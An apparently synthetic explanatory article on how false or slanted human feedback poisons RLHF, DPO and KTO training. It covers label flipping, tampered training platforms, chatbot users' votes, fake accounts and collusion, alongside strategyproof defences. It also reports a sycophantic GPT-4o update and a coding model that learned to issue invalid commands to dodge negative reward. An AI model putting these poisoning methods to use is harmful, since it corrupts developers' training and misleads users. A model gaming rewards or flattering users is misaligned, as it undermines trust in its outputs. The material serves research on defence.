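# How manipulated feedback distorts a trained policy over repeated rounds, and what limits it

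## How feedback trains a policy, and who can distort it

Developers train language models partly on human judgements of what the models write. Someone reads two answers and picks the better one, or taps a thumbs-up button, and the developer uses that report to make answers like the preferred one more likely. Feedback manipulation means supplying false or slanted reports to change what the system learns. It is a kind of data poisoning attack, in which someone inserts or alters training records to change the resulting model. It also resembles the much older practice of tactical voting, in which a voter misstates a preference without breaking into anything.

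The *policy* is the rule that maps a prompt to a response, here usually the language model itself. A *rater* is any person or AI model whose judgement of outputs becomes a training signal, including ordinary users, and a *labeller* is a rater whom a developer recruits. A *record* is one vote or comparison. A *round* is one cycle of collecting records, updating the policy and deploying it again. The updated policy writes the responses that raters judge next, so a distortion in one round can carry over into the next round's data.

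### One round, step by step

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to hire 40 contractors, who ranked several model responses to each prompt. The team then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which response a contractor would prefer, and adjusted the language model (the policy) so that the reward model scored its responses higher. Developers can repeat the reward-model and policy training indefinitely, collecting new comparisons on the current best policy, though most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from earlier versions that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

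Comparisons become scores through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives responses a and b the scores r(x,a) and r(x,b) for a prompt x, the probability that a rater picks a is

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

Raters split evenly when the gap is 0 and pick *a* about 73% of the time when it is 1. The probabilities depend only on the gap. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same amount to every score changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine an absolute level of quality.

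Fitting the reward model runs the formula backwards: the developer looks for the scores that make the collected reports most probable. Some toy arithmetic shows how false reports enter. Let 100 raters compare a and b, and let 73 choose a. The best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), about 0.99. If ten of the 73 report b instead, the gap drops to ln(63/37), about 0.53, so a tenth of the votes has removed nearly half of the gap. (A real reward model shares its parameters across many prompts, so false reports on this prompt would also move scores elsewhere, and honest reports elsewhere would pull some of them back.)

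The developer then updates the policy to maximise the average score minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The best policy under that objective multiplies the reference odds of a over b by e^(gap/β). With β at 0.5, the honest gap in the example multiplies the odds by 7.3, and the distorted gap by only 2.9.

Repeated rounds can compound a much smaller distortion. As another illustration, suppose honest raters split 50 to 50 between responses a and b, but five of those who favour b report a. The split becomes 55 to 45, and with the same β the odds of a rise by a factor of about 1.5. If the same five false votes recur and the developer uses each new policy as the next reference, the odds reach roughly 7.4 to 1 after five rounds. That gives a an 88% share, even though raters like it no better than b. A developer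 can stop the distortion from building up in the model's weights by restarting each round from an old checkpoint, but it may still build up in the accumulated data.

Fitting a reward model combines many people's judgements into one ranking. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews work showing that common preference-learning objectives amount to voting rules, most notably the Borda count, which credits an option for every rival it beats on every ballot. The fitted reward model therefore contains a voting rule even if the developer had none in mind, and an insincere comparison affects it much as an insincere ballot affects an election.

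### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to do this, known as DPO. It relies on a formula that links a reward to the best policy for that reward. The reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of how much more likely the best policy makes it than the reference policy does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so that term cancels. The developer can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

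DPO weights a comparison more heavily the more the current policy's ordering of the pair contradicts the reported preference. When the reports are honest, this concentrates training on the policy's mistakes. But a false report often contradicts an ordering the policy has right, and then it also gets a high weight.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also does without paired responses. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, base the method on Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses against a reference point. Each record is one response marked good or bad. Training raises the probability of good responses and lowers that of bad ones, measured against a baseline for how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues report results equal to or better than DPO's for models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and KTO still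 matched DPO with up to 90% fewer examples of good responses. They also stress that such data is cheaper and more abundant than comparisons. This matters for security because any thumbs-up in a chat log can serve as a KTO record, whereas a developer has to arrange a comparison.

### Why someone would misreport

A labeller may want a different policy from the one honest feedback would produce. Suppose that most labellers slightly favour short answers and one favours long answers. That labeller can push the policy towards longer answers by voting for the long answer even when the short one is plainly better. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) models such a labeller as having true preferences but possibly reporting different ones if the resulting policy suits them better. A labeller who misreports strategically need not be malicious, and may sincerely think that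 everyone would be better off with the resulting policy.

Other raters don't care about the policy and want pay or influence. A labeller who is paid per comparison gains by clicking quickly instead of reading. If the developer gives more weight to raters who agree with the majority, a rater gains by reporting what they expect the majority to say. The argument for worrying about these raters rests on their incentives. Careless clicking adds noise to the training data, while guessing at the majority view can produce a consensus that nobody holds.

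Other attackers want to cause harm, for instance by making a model repeat a false claim or write insecure code. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) used both as targets, along with fake financial news. These attackers may need only a narrow change, and they have good reason to leave the rest of the model's behaviour alone, because a general decline would draw attention.

The reverse problem, in which training on approval produces a model that manipulates its raters, is a separate subject.

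### What a manipulator can touch

A manipulator with the narrowest access can only vote. The developer supplies the prompt and the responses, and the manipulator chooses which response to call better. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes this as arguably the most realistic scenario, in which a malicious annotator can flip a preference but cannot edit any text. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) examines an attacker under the same restriction and explains that the attack is hard because the votes are discrete choices instead of numerical rewards, and their effect on the policy is indirect and difficult to predict.

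An ordinary chatbot user has more opportunity to distort training, because the user also writes the prompt. In the threat model of Hillel and colleagues, the user sets the prompt and the vote, while the model always samples the response. The user can still influence what the model is likely to write through the wording of the prompt, and their experiments shifted a model's factual claims this way.

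Much of the earlier research assumed that the attacker controls whole records: prompt, responses and label. Hillel and colleagues object that this presumes a privileged position, and *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) objects similarly to assuming access to an entire preference dataset. The assumption fits some real situations. Rafailov and colleagues note that practitioners would like to reuse public preference datasets instead of gathering their own, and a contributor to such a dataset may write complete records. Even this access does not guarantee success, because an attacker may have to add many false records to distort the trained policy, according to a 2025 theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues cited in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*.

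An attacker who controls the rating or training platform has the widest access. Entezami and Naseh study a tampered version of the software that developers use to run RLHF; one such open-source library, TRL, had passed 8 million downloads when they wrote. In their scenario, a developer wants to reduce hate speech. The tampered platform uses a classifier to find comparisons on that topic and swaps the chosen and rejected responses before it fits the reward model. When the platform swapped every targeted pair, the accuracy of a small reward model based on DistilBERT fell from 65.7% to 59.1%. When it swapped half of them, the accuracy of a reward model based on GPT-2 fell only from 66.7% to 66.0%. Both models were weak even when trained on clean data, and a developer who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss the second case.

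Rules that reward raters for honesty would not prevent that scenario, because no rater lies in it. Differential privacy, which caps the effect of any single record on the result, also offers little protection when one party rewrites thousands of records.

### User ratings in deployed models

How much an ordinary user can influence a model depends on whether its developer trains on user reactions. Several developers have published accounts of doing so. The best known, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains why the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began a full rollback on 28 April, which took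 about a day.

Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI judged that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user votes can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Nobody had manipulated the feedback, and OpenAI's account does not isolate the votes as the cause, since the update also changed how the model handled memory and fresher data. The account does show that ordinary users' votes were used to train a very widely used model, and that OpenAI thought they had probably amplified an unintended shift.

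The tests before launch had a related weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small share of users and judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same sort of signal used in training. The results looked good, and OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. A manipulator who could sway votes in both training and the trial would distort both the model and the check on it.

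In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model on the heart reactions that users leave on the Meta AI chatbot's messages. In a live test, the policy that gave this signal the most weight drew 28% more hearts than the baseline, with some loss on the team's own measures of helpfulness and safety. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the team raised the share of hearts to 10% in its training set of a million examples. The set therefore held at most 100,000 hearts, which would take about 100 million messages to collect. Someone who wants to sway the reward model has to outweigh only other people's hearts, which are far fewer than their messages. Han and colleagues call user feedback "occasionally adversarial", but they did no major filtering and kept the adversarial examples, relying on a separate safety reward to contain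 the effects.

Meta used users' reactions more cautiously in a later system. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for social chat, eight of which Meta deployed on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web after a public launch in July 2024. The main reward comes from comparisons by trained annotators, because user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. The team kept two of the user signals it tried to help select training examples: the predicted chance of a thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user continues the conversation. Users still influence each version through the conversations that Meta samples from live traffic. Meta caps each chat character at 3% of those conversations, which keeps popular characters from dominating the data but does not limit how much one person contributes.

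The shortest published rounds come from Cursor, which makes a programming tool with its own model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, dated to March 2026 by the machine-learning tutorial site Daily Dose of DS) describes how the company serves a version of the model to users, turns their responses into reward signals, updates the weights, tests the result and deploys it, as often as every five hours. OpenAI, by comparison, counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year. Cursor's users can supply feedback without pressing a rating button. In one trial, the company measured success by how often the model's edits stayed in the user's code, which rose by 2.28%, and how often users sent a dissatisfied follow-up, which fell by 3.13%.

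Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that each step from user behaviour to reward can go wrong. Their pipeline at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since those attempts never earned a negative reward. They fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. They argue that live users are a safeguard because people with work to finish are less forgiving than a benchmark and expose such tricks quickly. This assumes that users are honest. An account trying to manipulate the reward could produce the same signals as a satisfied programmer who kept the edits.

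## Why a labeller can gain by misreporting, and which rules prevent it

A labeller whose preferences differ from other people's can often get a better policy by misrepresenting them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, gives an example with two labellers. Each response is described by two features, say detail and friendliness. Response a has the features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). A labeller's utility from a response is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the weight that labeller gives it. The first labeller cares only about detail and has the weights (1, 0), while the second cares only about friendliness and has the weights (0, 1).

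The developer estimates each labeller's weights from that labeller's votes, then trains the policy to give the response with the highest total utility. Zhong and colleagues proposed such a method, called Pessimistic Social Welfare, in 2024.

| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller's true utility | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second labeller's true utility | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
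| First labeller's apparent utility after misreporting | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total after the misreport | 1/2 | 3/4 |

When both labellers are honest, response a has the higher total, so the developer trains the policy to give a. Now suppose the first labeller votes like someone with the weights (1, −1), who dislikes friendliness as much as they like detail. Response a then appears to be worth nothing to them, so b has the higher total and the developer trains the policy to give b. The first labeller's true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the second's falls from 1/2 to 0.

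The lie would be hard to spot because labellers submit votes, not weights. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first labeller would pick b over a about 56% of the time if honest and 68% of the time with the false weights, which would look like a slightly firmer opinion. Simply exaggerating would also work, since if the first labeller claimed the weights (3, 0), the totals would be 2 for a and 2.25 for b.

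A labeller can still gain by misreporting when the method protects the worst-off labeller instead of maximising the total. MaxMin-RLHF picks the response whose least satisfied labeller does best. Suppose the second labeller now has weights (1/2, 1/2). Response a gives both labellers 1/2, while b gives the first 3/4 and the second 3/8, so the method picks a. If the first labeller again claims (1, −1), a appears to leave them worst off, with 0, so the method switches to b and their true value rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

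### What strategyproofness requires

A training method is *strategyproof* if no labeller can raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever the other labellers report. Write π(D) for the policy that the method learns from the data D, and u_i for the utility of labeller i. If D_i is the labeller's honest data, D̃_i is data that follows any false set of weights, and D_{−i} is everyone else's data, the condition is

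$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_i(\pi(D_i, D_{-i}))\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[u_i(\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i}))\right]$$

The method is γ-strategyproof if a labeller can gain at most γ by misreporting, whatever data D_{−i} the other labellers submit. A labeller therefore doesn't need to guess what the others will do before deciding to be honest. The definition covers labellers who choose false preferences and vote according to them, but not those who flip individual votes afterwards. Kleine Buening and colleagues excluded these flips because a labeller might flip a vote simply to correct a noisy judgement.

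Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, adapt a classical result that treats a strategyproof rule as a menu. The other labellers' reports determine which outcomes a labeller can get, and the rule gives that labeller their favourite among them. The rule in the two-person example fails this condition because, given the second labeller's honest report, the first can get either a or b and prefers b, but gets a by reporting honestly.

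### How much damage one labeller can do

In that example, the lie reduces the two labellers' total utility by a quarter. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single lie can eliminate nearly all of the total utility when there is a third feature that nobody cares about.

To use round numbers in place of the original symbols, suppose ten labellers each put a weight of 0.1 on the first feature, and an eleventh puts a weight of 1 on the second. Response a scores 0.9999 on the first feature and 0 on the others. Response b scores 0.01 on the second feature and 0.99995 on the third. If everyone reports honestly, the total is 0.9999 for a and 0.01 for b, so the policy chooses a. The eleventh labeller gets nothing from a, so they falsely report a weight of 1 on the third feature and 0 on the others. This raises b's apparent total to 0.99995, just above a's, and the policy switches to b. The labellers'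 true total is now 0.01, all of it going to the eleventh. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number brings that total as close to zero as one likes, which is why the policy can be "almost arbitrarily bad".

The ten honest labellers have weak preferences, which together only just match the strongest preference that the method lets one person report. If each had a weight of 1 instead of 0.1, response a's total would be about 10 and the lie would fail. A developer could block this attack by capping the strength of any one labeller's estimated preferences. But a cap would not stop the first labeller in the two-person example, who can win by reporting weights no larger overall than their true ones.

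### Why no method is both honest and good in every case

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any strategyproof training method must sometimes serve its labellers very badly. Their proof relies on a theorem about elections that Gibbard and Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. By that theorem, if a voting rule involves no chance and can elect at least three candidates, either some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting or the rule is a dictatorship, which always elects one fixed voter's favourite.

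The proof turns an election into a training problem. It uses a single prompt, with one response for each candidate. Each labeller values their favourite response at 1, their second favourite at just under 1 and the rest at close to 0. If no labeller could manipulate the training method, no voter could manipulate the resulting voting rule. Such a method must therefore either follow one labeller or limit its output to two responses.

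A method that always follows one labeller, or that can only choose between two responses, can pick a response far worse than the best one. Suppose the method always follows the first of ten labellers, who values response a at 1 and response b at 0.99. The other nine value b at 1 and a at 0. The method picks a, for a total value of 1, when b would give 9.99. The first labeller gains 0.01 from this, while the other nine lose 9 in total. A method limited to two responses fails when every labeller prefers a third.

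Randomising does not help much, because Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a mixture of dictatorships and two-candidate rules. Suppose ten labellers each value a different favourite response at 1, the same second choice at 0.99, and every other response at about 0. The shared second choice is worth 9.9 in total, but picking a labeller at random and giving them their favourite yields only about 1. The two-candidate rules do not fix this either, because with enough possible responses they will rarely pick the one that everybody likes.

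In the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/K of the best possible total, where K is the number of labellers. With 40 labellers, the size of InstructGPT's team, that limit is 2.5%. Collecting more votes does not raise the limit, because it holds even with perfect knowledge of the reported preferences.

The published abstract of *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* limits this result to the worst case. The theorem shows that every strategyproof method does this badly on some set of preferences, but it does not predict how the method will do on the preferences of actual labellers. If all labellers agree, for example, even a dictatorship, which follows only one of them, gives them the best policy. The theorem also assumes that labellers might rank three or more responses in any order. A developer who can rule out some preferences, or some combinations of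 responses, may be able to avoid the trade-off between strategyproofness and policy quality.

### Exaggeration in ordinary pooled training

The methods so far estimate each labeller's preferences separately, whereas standard RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's votes. Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse this case, again assuming that utility is a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that the resulting model has the same effect on everyone's average utility as picking a labeller at random for each prompt and copying that labeller's choice.

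A labeller can gain by exaggerating their preferences. Suppose a labeller mildly prefers a to b and, under the Bradley-Terry model, would honestly choose a over b about 60% of the time. If they vote as though their preference were five times as strong, they choose a 88% of the time, and at ten times the strength, 98%. Each increase makes the trained model somewhat more likely to give the response they prefer. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that no best report exists in this setting, because a stronger claim always gains a little more. The labeller's share of the data limits the gain. If 100 labellers contribute equally, one labeller going from 60% to nearly 100% shifts the model by about 0.4 percentage points.

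Labellers can gain by exaggerating because honest votes are noisy. If they always pick the response they prefer, however slight the preference, they cannot exaggerate any further. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that pooled training becomes strategyproof in this limit, with each question settled by a separate vote in which a response's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because each vote is between two options. The gap from this limit shrinks exponentially as a labeller's weakest preference grows stronger. Labellers whose preferences are all strong therefore have little to gain from exaggerating, while those who judge many close calls have more.

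The result applies to a deployed model that chooses between pairs of responses with the same probabilities that the reward model learned from the votes. Developers usually train the policy towards the highest-scoring response instead, which gives labellers another way to gain by misreporting. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to a mixed group's votes ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's score therefore depends partly on how often labellers prefer it to responses that have no chance of winning.

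Voters have long exploited this feature of the Borda count by ranking a strong rival below candidates whom they like less. Suppose three labellers rank four responses, and a response scores one point each time a labeller ranks it above another response. Two labellers rank the responses a, b, c, d and the third ranks them b, a, c, d, so a wins by 8 points to 7. If the third labeller instead reports b, c, d, a, the score of a drops to 6 and b wins with 7. The third labeller still truthfully reports preferring b to a, and misreports only by ranking c and d above a.

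This lie would hurt the labeller if the deployed model faced separate choices between a and c, or a and d, because the model would give the worse answer more often in those cases. The labeller never suffers that harm when the policy simply gives the top-scoring response. An and Du add that people who understand the aggregation rule can also influence the outcome by choosing which comparisons to provide, which is a concern wherever contributors supply whole records.

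Strategyproof voting on each question also has a drawback, because it ignores how strongly labellers prefer one response to another. Suppose nine labellers prefer response a by 0.1 each and one prefers response b by 5. Response b is better by 4.1 in total, but a randomly chosen labeller picks response a 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the best possible improvement over a coin toss can exceed the improvement from random selection of labellers by an arbitrarily large factor.

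They also tested how often real preferences look like this, using data on kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and language model responses (from 2,387 annotators). The strategyproof method lost a limited fraction of the best possible welfare, and less where majorities were larger. Some annotators of the language model responses still ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random, but this also happened under ordinary RLHF and under the policy with the highest total utility. These results make the worst-case theorems less alarming for the populations studied, but they don't show what would happen if someone joined the labelling pool to create the bad case.

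### Replacing the average with a median

When reports are summed or averaged, a labeller can gain by exaggerating because a more extreme report always moves the result further. A median does not have this weakness. Suppose three labellers have weights of −2, 1 and 4 on response length, and the developer will lengthen responses if the combined weight is positive and shorten them if it is negative. The mean and the median are both 1. If the labeller at −2 claims −8, the median stays at 1, but the mean falls to −1 and the developer shortens responses.

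That labeller can move the median only by reporting a weight above 1, which moves it further from what they want. The other two reports, 1 and 4, give the third labeller a menu of medians from 1 to 4, and an honest report of −2 already gets them the lowest, 1.

With several features, the natural extension is to take the median of each one separately, which is called the coordinate-wise median. Results from a related problem, *facility location*, suggest that developers have few other choices. The problem is to pick a point, such as the site for a library, when each person wants it near their own ideal spot. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) cites earlier research showing that, on a flat plane, a rule must be a coordinate-wise median along some pair of axes if it treats everyone alike, is strategyproof and never picks a point when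 another would suit someone better and nobody worse.

A median has the drawback of ignoring how strongly people feel. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) gives the example of three voters at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each cares about a different thing, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). A developer using it would conclude that the group cares about nothing, whereas the average would give each concern a third of its full weight.

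### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Labellers do not report their weights directly, so a developer has to estimate them from noisy votes before taking a median. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method for this, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates, the weights that make the observed votes most probable). It works as follows:

1. Keep each labeller's votes separate, and estimate that labeller's weights from them.
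2. Around each estimate, mark out the set of weights that the votes leave plausible. The set is narrow for features that the labeller's comparisons tested well and wide for the others.
3. Pick one plausible set of weights for each labeller and take the median feature by feature. Do this for every possible combination of picks, and keep all the resulting medians.
4. Score each policy by its average utility under whichever of those medians is least favourable to it. This is the pessimistic step.
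5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

If the plausible ranges for three labellers on a single feature are −0.5 to 0.3, 0.2 to 0.8, and 1 to 2, the median must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Because the median is always positive, the pessimistic policy raises the feature. If the middle labeller's range were −0.1 to 0.8 instead, the median could be negative, and the pessimistic policy would keep the feature at a neutral level.

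With perfect knowledge of everyone's reported weights, the method is exactly strategyproof under an assumption about the available policies. Estimation error weakens this, because a noisy estimate can turn a labeller's small positive weight into a negative one, and a labeller may misreport to guard against that. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the possible gain. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no larger than

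$$\text{constant} \times \kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(K/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons from each labeller. The coverage coefficient κ_i measures how poorly labeller i's comparisons cover the possible policies, so a larger value means a weaker guarantee. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound is of order κ_i√(d/n), so quadrupling the number of comparisons from each labeller halves the bound on what a labeller can gain by misreporting.

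The coefficient has to account for every policy that a lie might produce, not just the best one. The labeller cannot change the coefficient, because it depends on which pairs they see and not on how they vote. This holds for recruited labellers, but a chatbot user who writes the prompts also influences which responses get compared, and so can influence the coefficient.

The guarantee is also much stronger for a professional labeller than for an occasional user. With d = 100 features and n = 10,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is 0.1, but with 100 comparisons it is 1. Most people who tap a heart or a thumbs-up leave far fewer than 100. The constant grows exponentially with the largest possible utility of a response, because when utilities are far apart a labeller almost always votes the same way, and it is hard to tell from those votes how strong the preference is.

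A labeller who likes a feature may still overstate how much, to keep noise from turning the estimate negative. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their guarantee on the policy's quality still holds in this case, because overstating a preference in its true direction only makes the estimate more likely to have the right sign.

### What the median costs, and the assumption behind it

The same paper bounds how far the policy can fall short of the one with the highest average utility. With C measuring how well the comparisons cover that best policy (smaller is better), the shortfall is at most

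$$\text{constant} \times \sqrt{\frac{d \log(K/\delta)}{K}} + \text{constant} \times K\,C\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(K/\delta)}{n}}$$

The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as the number of labellers grows. The second term comes from estimation error, and it grows with the number of labellers unless each one answers more comparisons. With ten times as many labellers, each would need to answer about a hundred times as many comparisons to hold the estimation error steady, or a thousand times as many in total. The bound is an upper limit, and actual losses may be much smaller. But it still includes the factor of K when all labellers have identical preferences and no reason to lie.

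The proof also relies on the median of many labellers being close to their average. That is reasonable if preferences are roughly symmetric, but not in general. Suppose 90% of labellers have a weight of 1 on some feature and 10% have a weight of −10. The average is −0.1, so the best policy lowers the feature, but the median is 1, so the method raises it. Recruiting more labellers from the same population does not fix this. The claim that the method converges to the best policy therefore needs some condition that rules out lopsided preferences like these, and the theorem does not state one.

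To escape the impossibility theorem, the method assumes that the available policies form a *hyperrectangle*, a box with any number of dimensions, so the developer can set each feature to any level without affecting the others. The choice of policy then splits into d separate questions, each about whether to raise or lower one feature, and a median can settle each question without rewarding misreporting. In the impossibility proof, by contrast, the features cannot vary independently, because giving one response more often means giving the others less often.

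The two-person example fails the assumption too, since no policy there can combine the detail of response b with the friendliness of response a. When features are tied together like this, a coordinate-wise median can reward misreporting. For example, suppose three labellers judge the same two responses, and their weights on detail and friendliness are (1, 0.4), (0.7, 1) and (0.7, 0). The medians are 0.7 and 0.4, which give a a score of 0.55 and b a score of 0.525, so a wins. The first labeller would get 0.7 from a and 0.75 from b. If they claim (1, −1), the median for friendliness falls to 0, the scores become 0.35 and 0.525, and b wins.

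Features of real text often depend on each other. For example, a response can hardly become much more detailed without becoming longer. The method also requires the relevant features to be known in advance and assumes that they stay fixed. Wojtowicz and colleagues make a similar assumption and caution that the guarantees cover only an approximation if alignment training changes the model's internal representation or if the features leave out something people care about. The median guarantee applies to a single batch of data. A median that counts all labellers equally does not identify the more accurate ones, even over many rounds.

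*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) takes another approach to limiting the gain from lying. It assumes that each group of people cares only about how often the policy gives its favourite response. Under the paper's training method, a group does best by naming its favourite truthfully. It may still gain by misreporting its other preferences, but the gain is bounded once every group has settled on its best strategy. Whether this helps in practice depends on how far people really care only about their first choice. (Differential privacy also limits how much a labeller can gain.)

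### Charging labellers for their influence

Economists also address misreporting by charging participants for their influence. The standard version, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the harm their report does to everyone else.

We can measure utility in the two-person example in dollars. If the first labeller lies and gets b, the second loses the 1/2 that they would have had from a, so the first owes 1/2. The first labeller's menu is now a for free or b for 1/2. Lying raises their utility from 1/2 to 3/4 before the charge but leaves them with 1/4 after it, so they do better by being honest. The second labeller owes 1/4 even when both are honest, because without them the first would have had b.

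Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider several groups that each submit a reward model to a developer. The ordinary VCG charge does not apply directly to language models because of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so they use a generalised charge that accounts for it. Each group then does best by truthfully reporting both its reward model and its size, and no group does worse by taking part than by staying out.

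VCG is often criticised because its calculations can be intractable. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, accept that nobody knows how to compute the classical mechanism efficiently in general. They say that their own way of combining preferences is a minimisation problem that simple methods such as gradient descent can solve, and that the charges are also easy to compute. However, the usual VCG charge for each participant depends on which policy the developer would have trained without them. Finding these policies is manageable for a few groups, but could take 40 extra training runs for 40 individual labellers.

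The harder objection is to using payments at all. Kleine Buening and colleagues call them "often impractical in real-world applications" and designed the median method to avoid them. A developer may be able to solve this problem for recruited labellers by subtracting the charge from their fixed fee, which would leave their incentives unchanged. An ordinary chatbot user receives no fee and would be unlikely to accept a charge for giving feedback. The charge also needs to be in the same units as the labeller's interest in the outcome. Votes can show how consistently someone prefers one response to another, but not how many dollars that preference is worth to them.

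### When labellers collude

Strategyproofness protects against one labeller acting alone. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* cites a 2015 result by Sui and Boutilier that the coordinate-wise median's protection does not extend to groups. Labellers in a group can trade votes across features, each giving way on a feature they care little about to gain on one they care about more.

Suppose a policy can set each of two features to +1 or −1. Anna has the weights (5, −1), Ben has (−1, 5) and Carla has (−5, −5). The median weight is −1 for both features, so the policy sets both to −1. Anna and Ben each get a utility of −4, and Carla gets 10. If Anna and Ben agree to report positive weights on both features, the policy sets both to +1, and they get 4 each while Carla gets −10. Neither could have gained alone. If only Anna had misreported, by giving the second feature a positive weight,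 her utility would have fallen to −6. The features vary independently in this example, so assuming independence does not prevent the trade.

VCG charges can fail in a similar way. Suppose two labellers would each gain 0.25 if the policy gave b instead of a, and a third would lose 1. Honest reports lead to a. If the first two each claim a gain of 2, the policy switches to b. Neither owes anything, because the other's claimed gain of 2 would be enough by itself to outweigh the third labeller's loss of 1.

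*Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) notes that when there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, only dictatorships resist lies by individuals or groups. The paper therefore examines a weaker standard, under which a rule only has to prevent obvious manipulations, roughly those that look profitable when best or worst cases are compared. For generalised median rules, which combine fixed ballots with the voters' ballots, it works out the largest coalition that the rule can withstand. That size depends on how many options a coalition can block, so a designer can raise or lower it by changing the fixed ballots. An and Du list resistance to coalitions with realistic limits on their size and knowledge as an open problem for learned voting rules.

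A person who controls several accounts can shift the median without making a deal with other labellers. Suppose seven honest labellers have weights of −3, −2, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a feature, so the median is 2. Adding four fake labellers who all report −10 lowers the median to −2 and reverses the policy, although the fakes make up little more than a third of the enlarged group. Reports of −3 would have had the same effect. A median limits how much each account can achieve by exaggerating, but it counts every account separately even when one person controls several.

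## Poisoning a deployed model through ratings

How far false ratings can change a real language model depends on what the attacker controls. Researchers have tested attacks that use a corrupt platform, reversed labels or ordinary users' votes, mostly on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### A corrupt rating platform

Entezami and Naseh tested their tampered platform, which reverses comparisons about hate speech, on a dataset of 6,192 comparisons. The platform's classifier flagged about a quarter of them, so reversing every flagged comparison corrupted about 1,550. Their mildest attack reversed a quarter of the flagged comparisons, or about 6% of the dataset.

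They then used the reward models to train three versions of GPT-2, with 117 million to 762 million parameters, and scored the responses with a reward model trained on clean data. Policies trained with a corrupted reward model tended to score lower, and even the mildest attack shifted the scores noticeably. But the pattern varied between models, and the largest model's scores moved closer to zero.

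These scores are a rough guide, because the clean reward models were weak and Entezami and Naseh did not ask people to judge the policies' responses. One of their reward models was also slightly less accurate after the platform reversed a quarter of the flagged pairs than after it reversed half, so differences of this size may be partly noise. We can tell from the experiment that tampering changed the policies, but we can't tell how much more hate speech they wrote as a result.

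### Reversed labels

An attacker who can reverse only a few labels does much more damage by choosing them carefully. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons from two safety datasets, after reversing 0.5% to 5% of the labels. They picked some pairs at random and others by the gap between the scores a reward model gave the two responses.

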